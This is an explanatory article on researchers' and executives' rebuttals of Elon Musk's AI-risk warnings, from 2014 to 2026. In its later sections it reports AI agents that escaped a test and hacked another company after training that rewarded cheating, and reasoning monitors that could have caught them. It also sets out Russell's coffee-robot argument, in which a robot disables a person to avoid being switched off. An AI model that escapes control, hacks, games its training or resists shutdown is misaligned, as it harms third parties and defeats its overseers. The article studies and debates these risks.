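# Critics of Elon Musk's warnings about AI: LeCun, Ng, Brooks, Ma and others

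## What Musk warned of, and what there was to dispute

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has said publicly since 2014 that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity and that governments should regulate it before it does great harm. He is not an AI researcher. Several researchers and some heads of large technology companies answered that he was wrong or worrying far too early. They were still arguing in late 2026, by which time both AI and Musk's position had changed a great deal.

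An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing Go or labelling photographs, and all the AI products in use in 2014 were narrow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people can. Superintelligence means a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Musk's warnings concern AGI and superintelligence, but most AI researchers in 2014 worked on narrow AI, and in some of the early exchanges the two sides seem to be discussing different machines. Musk seldom uses the technical terms. He talks of AI "smarter than" any one person, or than everybody put together, and doesn't specify how anyone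 would measure that.

### The warnings from 2014 to 2025

Musk's first well-known warning was a tweet in August 2014. He recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom on what might happen once machines surpass people in general intelligence, and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In another tweet he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system, so he meant a species whose only role is to switch on its successor.

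In October of that year, Musk spoke to students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, he guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". He compared its makers to the man in stories who is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water, which he said "didn't work out". He also said he was increasingly inclined to support some regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international.

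The first objections came at once, from outside the field. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* quotes a reply from the investor Roger McNamee, who told CNBC that worrying about AI was "irrelevant" in a world with mass surveillance and unwinnable wars. He thought people might well pollute the earth beyond repair long before AI worked. McNamee considered other problems far more pressing and did not examine whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

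Musk made his fullest case for regulation on 15 July 2017, answering questions at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. Andrew London's *Elon Musk warns 'AI is a fundamental risk'* puts the audience at 32 governors. Normally, Musk said, bad things happen, the public protests, and after many years a government sets up a regulatory agency. He thought that tolerable for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because none of them could threaten civilisation as a whole. With AI, he said, it would be too late by the time governments reacted.

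He then argued that companies would not slow down by themselves, in remarks quoted by Morris (2017) in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*. If a firm paused to check its work, he said, its shareholders would tell it that a competitor was moving faster, so only a regulator could make "all the teams in the game" pause together. This coordination problem would exist even if every manager in the industry privately agreed with Musk.

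Musk also told the governors what the harm might look like. He expected robots to take over every job, but he worried more about software on the network. In his example, an AI tries to raise the value of investments in the defence industry by starting a war through hacking and disinformation. Such an AI could pursue a profitable goal by terrible means without hating anybody. Musk knew that these dangers sounded remote. The Register's *AI bots will kill us all!* (2017) quotes him as saying that "until people see robots going down the street killing people", they did not know how to react.

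In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter, the pause letter, drawn up by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. About a week earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4, a large language model, which is the kind of AI system that learns from vast amounts of text and underlies today's chatbots. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. The laboratories were to spend the time writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The signatories objected to the race towards ever larger and less predictable models, and work on AI in general could continue. The dangers listed in the letter included propaganda, the loss of jobs, and "nonhuman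 minds" that might eventually outnumber and replace people. The letter gave no dates for these dangers, so a person could sign it without sharing Musk's view of how soon such machines would come. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, also signed, but no major laboratory paused.

Musk gave dates a year later. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the next year and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. Early in 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the first would happen "next year, or a couple of years" and the second in 2029 or 2030. In *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us*, Reilly sets the Rogan forecast beside remarks Musk made at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024, which give part of his reasoning. Musk said there that AI was getting ten times better every year, so it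 would be 10,000 times better in four years. The multiplication is right, but he did not say what measure of improvement he was using, and the conclusion depends on the rate holding for four years.

In Riyadh, Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent. In March 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked him how likely it was that killer robots would annihilate humanity, and he answered 20 percent, "maybe 10 per cent", within five to ten years. Heise's *Musk warns* reports that he again said 20 percent at a Saudi-US investment forum that May. He describes the other 80 percent as the chance of extreme prosperity for all. Reilly asks how anybody could attach such numbers to the behaviour of a mind that Musk himself says would be beyond human comprehension. That is a fair question, and the figure is best read as one well-placed observer's rough judgement. But even if the true figure were 1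 percent, it would not follow that governments could ignore the risk.

### Musk as a builder of AI

Musk issued many of these warnings while paying engineers to make AI. In 2015 he helped found OpenAI, then a non-profit research company, and he was its co-chairman when he addressed the governors. He left its board in 2018. In 2023 he registered xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in the same month he signed the pause letter. Through Tesla he has also sold AI for years, in the form of driving software that interprets images from a car's cameras, though no one considers this narrow AI a threat to humanity.

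By the summer of 2026, Musk's AI business was a division of SpaceX, which had bought the programming-software company Cursor for $60 billion. At his first meeting with Cursor's staff, Musk reportedly said that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that if nobody can control AI in the end, it should make no difference who builds it first. Landymore also noted that Musk had not argued that his company could be trusted more than its rivals.

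Musk had said in an interview a month before that since he could not stop AI, he would rather be inside the industry, where he might influence its direction. This partly answers the charge of inconsistency, but it relies on the large assumption that the first builders can shape a machine's goals before it escapes their control. The charge gives reason to doubt Musk's sincerity, or his fitness to lead on safety, but it does not bear on whether superintelligence would be dangerous. His own argument of 2017 also implied that companies would keep racing whatever their owners feared.

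### What he said in 2026

Musk's July 2026 interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, is the best single statement of what he now believes. He expected AI to exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five years, or about 2031, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026). That is two years later than he forecast in 2024. He said humans would probably no longer be in charge within ten years. If the gap in intelligence between AI and people grows far wider than the gap between people and chimpanzees, he argued, it is hard to see how people could stay in charge. He still put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026).

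Musk's forecast was as dark as before, but he drew a different lesson from it. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) quotes his advice to "look on the bright side" and his remark that one could be sad about the acceleration of AI "or join the club". Minton Beddoes asked whether he would board a rocket that had a 10 to 20 percent chance of exploding and killing him. 赵's *马斯克最新访谈* reports that he said yes and added that all anyone could do was make the bad outcome less likely. The comparison leaves out consent, since most of the people a hostile superintelligence would kill, unlike the rocket's passenger, have not chosen to take the risk.

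Musk, who had signed the pause letter, later said that he had seen no way to stop the progress of AI and robots, according to АПН's Russian news report *Илон Маск рассказал "Экономисту", что наступит век всеобщего изобилия* (2026). He had even concluded that if a stop button existed, it would probably be better not to press it, because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone.

His ideas about regulation had shifted too. He now wanted the leading companies to inspect one another's models before release, because he thought government officials lack the technical knowledge to judge them and competitors have a strong incentive to find faults. Governments would step in only if a company broke the agreement, according to InternetUA's *The Economist розкритикував прогнози Маска про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the editorial that *The Economist* published alongside the interview.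 The editors took Musk's forecasts seriously, even if his dates proved too early, but objected to his fatalism, which they thought could hinder efforts to build working controls.

A day after the interview was recorded, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, systems that take a series of actions on their own to complete a task, had escaped from a controlled test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, cited the incident in September when he called on developers to slow down. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, explains that Amodei wanted more time between major advances so that developers could test each new model properly, not a halt. Musk, who had said in July that nobody could slow AI down, replied on X with *'Dario is right'*, which Brewster (2026) used as his headline.

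In October Musk returned to his 2014 idea of humanity as a boot loader for machine intelligence. He now suggested that humanity might count it a success to spread superintelligence beyond Earth (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence*, 2026). Later that month he told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, in an interview that there was some chance AI would threaten human existence, but that he could do nothing to stop it (Колиниченко, *Маск*, 2026). He also called AI and robots the only way to solve the American national debt (Allen, *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*, 2026).

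### Four claims in one warning

Musk usually delivers all this in one breath, and his critics often answered in kind. It is easier to judge who was right after separating four claims:

- Capability: machines will surpass people at nearly all mental work.
- Timing: this will happen soon, within years or a couple of decades.
- Danger: such machines could destroy humanity or rule over it.
- Policy: governments should act before the harm appears.

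The timing claim presupposes the capability claim, but the four claims are otherwise largely independent. Someone could expect superintelligence by 2031 and think it will be harmless, or think it is a century away and very dangerous. The policy claim depends least on the others. It requires only that the danger be probable enough to justify acting, and the danger need not be near if good rules take decades to work out. One could even support early regulation because of disinformation and lost jobs alone. The policy claim is also the one on which Musk has changed his position most, from having regulators make everyone pause to having rivals check each other's work.

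Time will settle the claim about timing, and some of the evidence is already available. The claim about danger is much harder to test, because the full test would be the disaster itself. Anyone judging it beforehand has to rely on theory and on smaller failures such as the one at OpenAI.

### The five critics

Andrew Ng, who had helped to start Google's deep-learning group and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, answered the warnings in 2015. He mainly denied the timing claim, and therefore the need to act yet. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had made a similar argument in late 2014, and after the governors' meeting he disputed the policy claim as well. Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University who led AI research at Facebook (now Meta) for much of the period, expects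 machines to surpass people eventually and mainly denies the danger claim instead.

The other two spoke as businessmen. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, disputed the danger claim about a week after Musk spoke to the governors in 2017. Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba and its chairman when he debated Musk in Shanghai in August 2019, went further than the rest and denied the capability claim itself. All five had money or a career in AI or robotics, as Musk did, so suspicion about motives applies to both sides.

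## Andrew Ng and Rodney Brooks: the danger is too distant to work on

Andrew Ng gave the best-known reply to Musk in a 2015 interview. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In the full comparison, quoted in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said that centuries from now Mars might be so crowded and polluted that people were dying there, and somebody might ask how he could fail to care about them. But it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He used the line again at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. He did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one, according to Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

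Ng told Splinter that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but that this was too far off for him to know how to work on it. He was both making a forecast and claiming that people can do little to make a machine safe before they know roughly how it will work. The second claim is reasonable. For example, an engineer in 1850 who foresaw air travel could have done little about mid-air collisions.

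Ng's evidence for the forecast came from machine translation. Translation programs had by then been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that people learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He was right that the programs learned less efficiently than people, and large language models also need vastly more text than a person does. But they became good translators anyway, so an inefficient way of learning can still reach a high level of skill with enough data and computing.

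Ng worried more about jobs. In 2016 he predicted that AI would start replacing workers within a couple of years, and he suggested a basic income or, if the United States was not ready for that, paying people to study. Ten years later he thought this fear was overblown too, and argued that AI was creating far more jobs than it destroyed.

### Could anyone have worked on it?

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who later signed the pause letter, answered Ng in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat there. No such move was under way, but companies and governments were already spending heavily on making AI more capable.

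Which comparison fits depends on whether current work leads towards dangerous AI. Ng said in 2015 that he saw no realistic path from the software he and his colleagues were writing to software that turned evil. If he was right, Russell's comparison to colonists building their ship did not yet apply. Ng's view is hard to defend in 2026, when companies advertise AGI as their goal and Ng himself complains that some of them promise it within a few quarters.

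Ng's claim about research became outdated sooner. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them safety specialists, published a way to train a system using people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Companies later used this method to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse some dangerous requests. So two years after Ng's interview, people were doing useful work on controlling AI, using systems that were nothing like superintelligence.

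The agents that broke out of laboratory tests in 2026 gave researchers more to study. *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of The Batch, the newsletter Ng's company publishes, reports that OpenAI traced its agents' behaviour partly to training that had rewarded cheating. OpenAI also said that monitors that follow a model's reasoning would have flagged the Hugging Face break-in more than a day in advance, but it had not switched them on for those tests. Engineers can act on findings like these, but it is unclear whether such methods would control a superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to make AI pursue the aims its makers intend, said the company has no concrete plan for controlling one.

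Ng still rejects the warnings, which he called "much more science fiction than science" on Bloomberg TV in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, recalls that Ng told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the odds of AI causing human extinction were about one in 10 million over a century. Musk's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophe is at least a million times as high. Data on today's systems could not account for a gap that wide. Ng thinks of AI as a tool. In a letter printed the next day in The Batch's *Who's Responsible for Irresponsible AI?* (2026), he compared an agent to a hammer, saying that if he swings it and dents the wall, the fault is his.

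In the same letter, he wrote that there was "hard research and engineering work ahead to improve AI safety". He opposed a pause partly because engineers find faults by building and running systems, so a ten-year pause would delay the safety fixes by about ten years. By 2026 he was treating safety work as a normal part of engineering, though he had thought it premature when he made the Mars comparison in 2015. He still denies that the faults could end in extinction.

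### Brooks and the evil machine

Rodney Brooks published his first reply in November 2014, a few weeks after Musk's "demon" remark at MIT. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he told readers to relax, because it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that such a machine would have to intend harm, understand people's goals and motives well enough to outwit them, understand the physical world directly, and have hands or other tools that could outdo human ones. Building it would take thousands of scientists and engineers, most likely for centuries. With spectacular luck, he thought, AI might have the intentions of a lizard in 30 years.

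His example was the Roomba, which he thought was perhaps the most purposeful robot at the time. When its sensors detect dirt rattling in the suction system, it circles the spot until the noise stops. Yet it treats a person like any other obstacle and does not know that houses exist. Brooks did not think recent progress had solved this, since a program that could recognize pictures of cats still had no idea what a cat was and did not want anything.

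Some of these requirements now look unnecessary. The AI in Musk's speech to the governors starts a war through hacking and disinformation, which don't require hands. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need hands either. Within about ten years of the essay, large language models had gained a good working knowledge of human motives from text, without a robot body. It is harder to say whether a machine must intend harm to cause it, a question central to LeCun's objection.

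Brooks also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts had done no better than anyone else, and the predictions strongly tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that everybody was guessing. His objection to Musk's dates is fair, but it applies equally to the estimate of "centuries".

### Errors of prediction

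In September 2017, Brooks (2017) published a longer essay on seven errors that he thought were behind both fear of AI and hype about it. Four of the errors are overrating a technology in the short run and underrating it in the long run, crediting future AI with magical powers, assuming that a word like "learn" means the same for a machine as for a person, and imagining one astonishing machine arriving in an otherwise unchanged world, as in a Hollywood film. The other three are the most relevant to Musk's predicted dates.

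One error Brooks described is confusing performance with competence. Performance is doing a single task well, and competence is the wider ability we would expect of a person who could do that task. Someone who can say that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say what shape a Frisbee is, whether anyone can eat it and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the caption but could not answer any of those questions. Brooks thought that people saw a machine win at Go and assumed it knew everything a human champion would know.

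Chatbots that accept images now answer the Frisbee questions easily, so the example is dated, but the distinction is still useful. When Brooks first tried ChatGPT, it gave him detailed programming instructions that relied on nonexistent Apple library functions, a mistake no human programmer that fluent would have made. Ng similarly criticizes the fixed tests that companies use to compare models, because developers tune their models to the questions and each test covers only a small part of intelligence.

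Brooks also warned against false exponentials, where people wrongly assume that something will keep doubling. When he ran a laboratory at MIT, he used to show sponsors how much music storage an iPod costing about $400 had. It was 10 gigabytes in 2003 and doubled every year to reach 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have put about 160,000 gigabytes in a $400 iPod by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256 and cost more. Growth had stopped because 160 gigabytes was enough for any reasonable person's music collection. Growth can also stop at a physical limit, or it may never have been exponential at all, which Brooks thought was the case for AI. He argued that deep learning was a single breakthrough 30 years in the making, and that no law determined when the next would come.

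This is a good answer to Musk's 2024 calculation, which assumed a tenfold improvement every year. But it does not show that progress will stop, and progress continued in the years after the essay. Companies kept finding that larger models trained on more data could do more, and their customers, unlike the iPod's buyers, kept wanting more.

The last error is to expect fast deployment. Brooks had seen factories running Windows 3.0, which dates from 1990, and new plants still used controllers that imitated the electrical relays of the 1960s. Tesla was advertising for technicians to work on such controllers on the day he wrote. A driverless van had covered 20 kilometres of German motorway in 1987, but 30 years later nobody could buy a ride in a driverless vehicle. Brooks noted in the same essay that software is different because sending out another copy costs almost nothing. Chatbots and agents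 spread the way software does, so slow deployment gives much less protection against a danger on computer networks, where Musk said in 2017 that he expected it.

### Two replies to Musk in July 2017

Brooks had answered Musk two days after the governors' meeting, at a robotics event at MIT. *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, in Axios, quotes him as saying that the people issuing such warnings "share a common thread": they did not work in AI. He said that people who did work in AI knew how hard it was to get anything to work as a product. In an interview with TechCrunch, part of which appears in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again*, he named Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees among those giving the warnings.

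That was true of all three men, but there were already exceptions, such as Demis Hassabis, who had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling his company, DeepMind, to Google. The argument became untenable in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and he and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun for the work behind deep learning. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development, according to Fortune. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. In November 2026 more than 1,000 people, including Turing Award winners and Nobel laureates, signed a statement on the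 severe risks of Anthropic's work, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

Ng suspects that the industry stokes such fears for publicity and to obtain rules that would "pull up the ladder" against new competitors. Those motives could explain a company's press release about the dangers of AI, but they don't explain well why someone would resign over them. They also don't settle who is right. Counting the signatures on warnings doesn't settle it either, because Ng, Brooks and LeCun are experts too, and they disagree with the experts who signed.

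Brooks's other reply was about regulation. He told TechCrunch that a rule either changes something in the world or applies to nothing, in which case there is no reason to have it. "Tell me, what behavior do you want to change, Elon?" he asked, adding that regulating self-driving Teslas was a real issue.

Musk had in fact named a behaviour two days earlier, the race between companies. A regulator could also have required laboratories to report what they were building, which would have changed their behaviour without assuming anything about superintelligence. But Brooks had a point, because detailed technical rules drafted in the summer of 2017 would probably not have suited the systems that came later. The paper that led to large language models had come out only the month before, and hardly anybody saw what would follow.

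Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tried to write rules that did not depend on such forecasts. In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, in July 2017, he dismissed Musk's fears as a distraction and said that AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". By September he was proposing in *The New York Times* to regulate how people use AI, but not AI research. Under his rules an AI system would have to obey the laws that bind its human operator, disclose that it is not human, and keep confidential information private unless the source agreed to release it. Brooks praised the article, and the rules meet his test because they change present behaviour. But they apply only once somebody puts a system to use, and the OpenAI agents did their damage during a test, before release.

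The EU's AI Act goes further than Etzioni wanted, because it regulates general-purpose models themselves, such as those behind chatbots. Constantin points out that one paragraph of the Act lists both the risks Ng wants to prioritise, such as cyberattacks, and the loss of control he calls fiction, including models that copy themselves. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine the companies that provide them. Governments can therefore answer Brooks's question now, but they could not do so until the models existed.

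Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, took a position between Brooks and Musk. He told Discover that he had surveyed about 300 leading AI researchers and that most of them expected machines as smart as humans to take at least another 50 years. He therefore thought the danger Musk described didn't need immediate attention, but he wanted governments to start regulating the "stupid AI" of the day immediately, including biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. He also expected safety researchers to work out the necessary safeguards before superintelligence arrived. This conflicts with Ng's view, because Walsh's lack of urgency depended on other people already doing the work that Ng thought unproductive.

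### Code and mathematics since 2017

Brooks wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He took this as a sign of how far AI was from improving itself.

He was right about 2017, and the gap closed within nine years. By the start of 2026, programming agents could take a general description of a task, search a large body of existing code, run tests and return a working solution with little human help, as the researcher Tanmay Gupta describes in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026). Soon afterwards METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could finish about half of software tasks that take a skilled person 14.5 hours, though it warned that the figure was very noisy.

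Mathematics advanced even faster. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

At the start of 2026 Brooks granted that programming assistants had made real progress in a "high impact, but narrow" field. That was before the Riemann proof, and "narrow" seems wrong for a system that can both write code and produce such a proof. His account of how language models become useful has held up better. He argues that they produce plausible answers whether or not the answers are true, so their makers have to constrain them with other machinery. The proof checker Lean is an example, because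 it rejects any step that does not follow.

### Robot hands and household robots

Brooks has tracked the accuracy of his own forecasts, which is unusual in this debate. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and spaceflight and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had "held up pretty well" and that he had been a little too optimistic overall. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would appear between 2023 and 2027 and would grow out of work already published. Language models fulfilled that prediction in 2023, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing.

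Brooks had predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and in 2026 he found progress on them very slow. He had also expected no laboratory demonstration before 2026 of a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered American home with steps. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he wrote that there had still been none by that summer, and that the "homes" in promotional videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways. He knows the difficulty because a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes. In the same review he declared two more forecasts safe ahead of time. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot in service would help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and that none would carry a parcel from the van to inside the front door.

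His explanation is touch. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot* that a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch alone, and that engineers have no collection of touch data comparable to the text and images used to train other AI. Musk's Tesla trains its humanoid robot, Optimus, largely on videos of people doing tasks, and Brooks calls the idea of using such robots as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". Musk says that Optimus already does some jobs by itself in Tesla's factories and that the public will be able to buy one by the end of 2027. A factory is much tidier than a home, so both men could be right about what robots do today.

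The scorecard deserves some caution because Brooks grades it himself. Most of his forecasts are that something will not happen before a certain year, so they count as correct even if it never happens. He also made no forecast about programming or mathematics, where AI has advanced fastest. His record supports his doubts about robots but is little evidence about the software that worries Musk.

### Forecasts of human-level AI in 2026

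Forecasts still differ widely. Musk expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence by about 2031, and Hubinger's estimate implies a real chance of very powerful systems within ten years. Ng said in February that AGI was decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. Brooks does not expect a robot to be as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, or to understand people the way a six-year-old does before 2050.

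Part of the disagreement is over what counts as AGI. Brooks imagines a creature living in the physical world, and Ng's definition includes learning to drive. In his New Year letter, however, Ng proposed a test that a machine could pass without a body. A judge devises several days of work on an ordinary computer, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, and the machine passes if it does as well as a skilled person. This test is much closer to the abilities that Musk's warnings depend on, and a machine could pass it before robots can handle physical tasks such as climbing stairs.

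Even on Ng's own forecast, the Mars comparison has lost most of its force. Governments routinely plan decades ahead for things such as pensions and nuclear waste storage.

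## Yann LeCun: intelligence does not bring a wish to take control

Yann LeCun has long expected machines to surpass people. In February 2014, six months before Musk compared AI to nuclear weapons, LeCun called intelligent machines "clearly a matter of time" (Piatetsky, 2014, *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*). Around 2015 he agreed with Musk that important questions would arise once human-level AI was near, but he denied that it was near. He thought people should discuss the risk but not act on it yet, partly because the public already overestimated it.

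LeCun did support research on making AI do what people want. In 2015, he and Musk both signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which called this research "both important and timely". Ng called such work unproductive that same year.

In 2017 LeCun said human-level AI was decades away (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). In a later WIRED interview, reprinted by AIPressRoom as *How Not to Be Stupid About AI, With Yann LeCun*, he said it "could be years, it could be centuries". That range includes Musk's dates, so LeCun needs reasons to think superintelligence would be safe even if it came soon. He has argued that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, that present methods give machines no understanding of the physical world, and that AI will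 improve gradually enough for people to correct its faults.

### Evolution and the wish to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out the argument from evolution in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 article in Scientific American. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. Animals want to survive because natural selection favoured those that did, and among our often violent primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals gain rank. People therefore see intelligence and ambition together and assume that one produces the other. They argue that AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they will have whatever goals their makers give them.

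Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on the subject, notes that on this view people might have reason to fear intelligent aliens, which evolved, but not machines that people built.

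The argument works well against the film plot in which a computer wakes up and wants to rule. It is weaker when applied to large language models, which learn from text written by people and can pick up their evolved motives by imitation. Training is also a form of selection, because it rewards some behaviour over other behaviour, and OpenAI's agents learned to cheat that way. Zador and LeCun also concede that armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, though under human command. Such a war could be an existential catastrophe even if no machine wanted power.

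### The coffee-fetching robot

Stuart Russell thought the argument missed the point. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the Facebook thread in which he and LeCun argued about it after the article came out. They disagreed about instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help with almost any other goal. Money is an example for people, and staying switched on would be one for a machine, because it cannot finish its task while it is off.

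Russell's example was a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance that the person intervenes is 1 percent. If the robot ignores the person, it earns 0.99 points on average. If it presses the button first, it earns 1. Pressing the button is the best plan however small the chance of interference, even though nobody has given the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

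Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. In the example, that risk acts as a penalty for pressing the button. If the penalty is 0.05 points, the robot scores 0.95 by attacking, so it leaves the person alone. But if the chance of being switched off rises to 10 percent, ignoring the person scores only 0.90, and the robot attacks. To prevent every attack, the penalty must exceed whatever the robot could gain by attacking in any situation it might meet.

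LeCun said he understood the argument and thought it applied only in a fantasy world, where people were clever enough to build a superintelligence and foolish enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He gave five answers:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, and its owner can turn it off.
- Designers would include safeguards in the objective from the start.
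- They would also keep a way to add new ones when the machine did something unforeseen.
- Physics limits even the cleverest machine, and simple things can destroy it, as a virus can kill a person.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The answer about delivered coffee works for errands but not for open-ended goals, such as one participant's example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. LeCun compared guard machines to a police force with authority over AI systems only, but they need a safe objective too, as Yoshua Bengio pointed out in summing up the debate.

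His other answers depend mostly on whether people can write good objectives and repair bad ones. Russell said that Facebook, LeCun's employer, had built a system that reached billions of people and set it to maximise clicks, which was the wrong goal. LeCun replied that the company had noticed and changed the goal, as any institution does when an incentive has bad results. Both descriptions are accurate, but Facebook's software did not try to stop anyone from changing its goal. A capable machine told to fetch coffee might, for the same reason it might resist being switched off, because either would lead it to fetch less coffee.

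LeCun accepted that designers cannot predict every consequence of an objective and must be able to update it, but he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a machine that was both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1 percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of eight million lives.

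LeCun also said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that until somebody had begun to design one, the debaters were "arguing about the sex of angels". That was reasonable then, but by 2026 companies were selling agents that devise their own ways of completing a task, so the question is now practical.

### Learning to drive

In March 2024, Musk forecast that AI would soon surpass any single human. LeCun replied that if this were true, AI could already teach itself to drive in about 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old does. Musk's own company had vast amounts of driving data and still lacked a reliable self-driving car.

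He had made a similar point in a book of interviews published by Packt. A car learning by trial and error, using the methods of the day, would have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times before it learned not to, he said, whereas a teenager can avoid doing so even once because she can picture what would happen. LeCun calls this ability to predict the results of an action a world model. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he left Meta to build such models at a new company, AMI Labs, and regards large language models as a dead end. In a lecture at Brown, he said that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

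The driving test, like Ng's example of machine translation, measures how quickly a machine learns, not how good it eventually becomes. The slow progress of household robots supports LeCun's claims about the physical world, but not his claims about dangers on computer networks. He told Axios in May 2026 that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning", according to Capacity. That claim is hard to maintain after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

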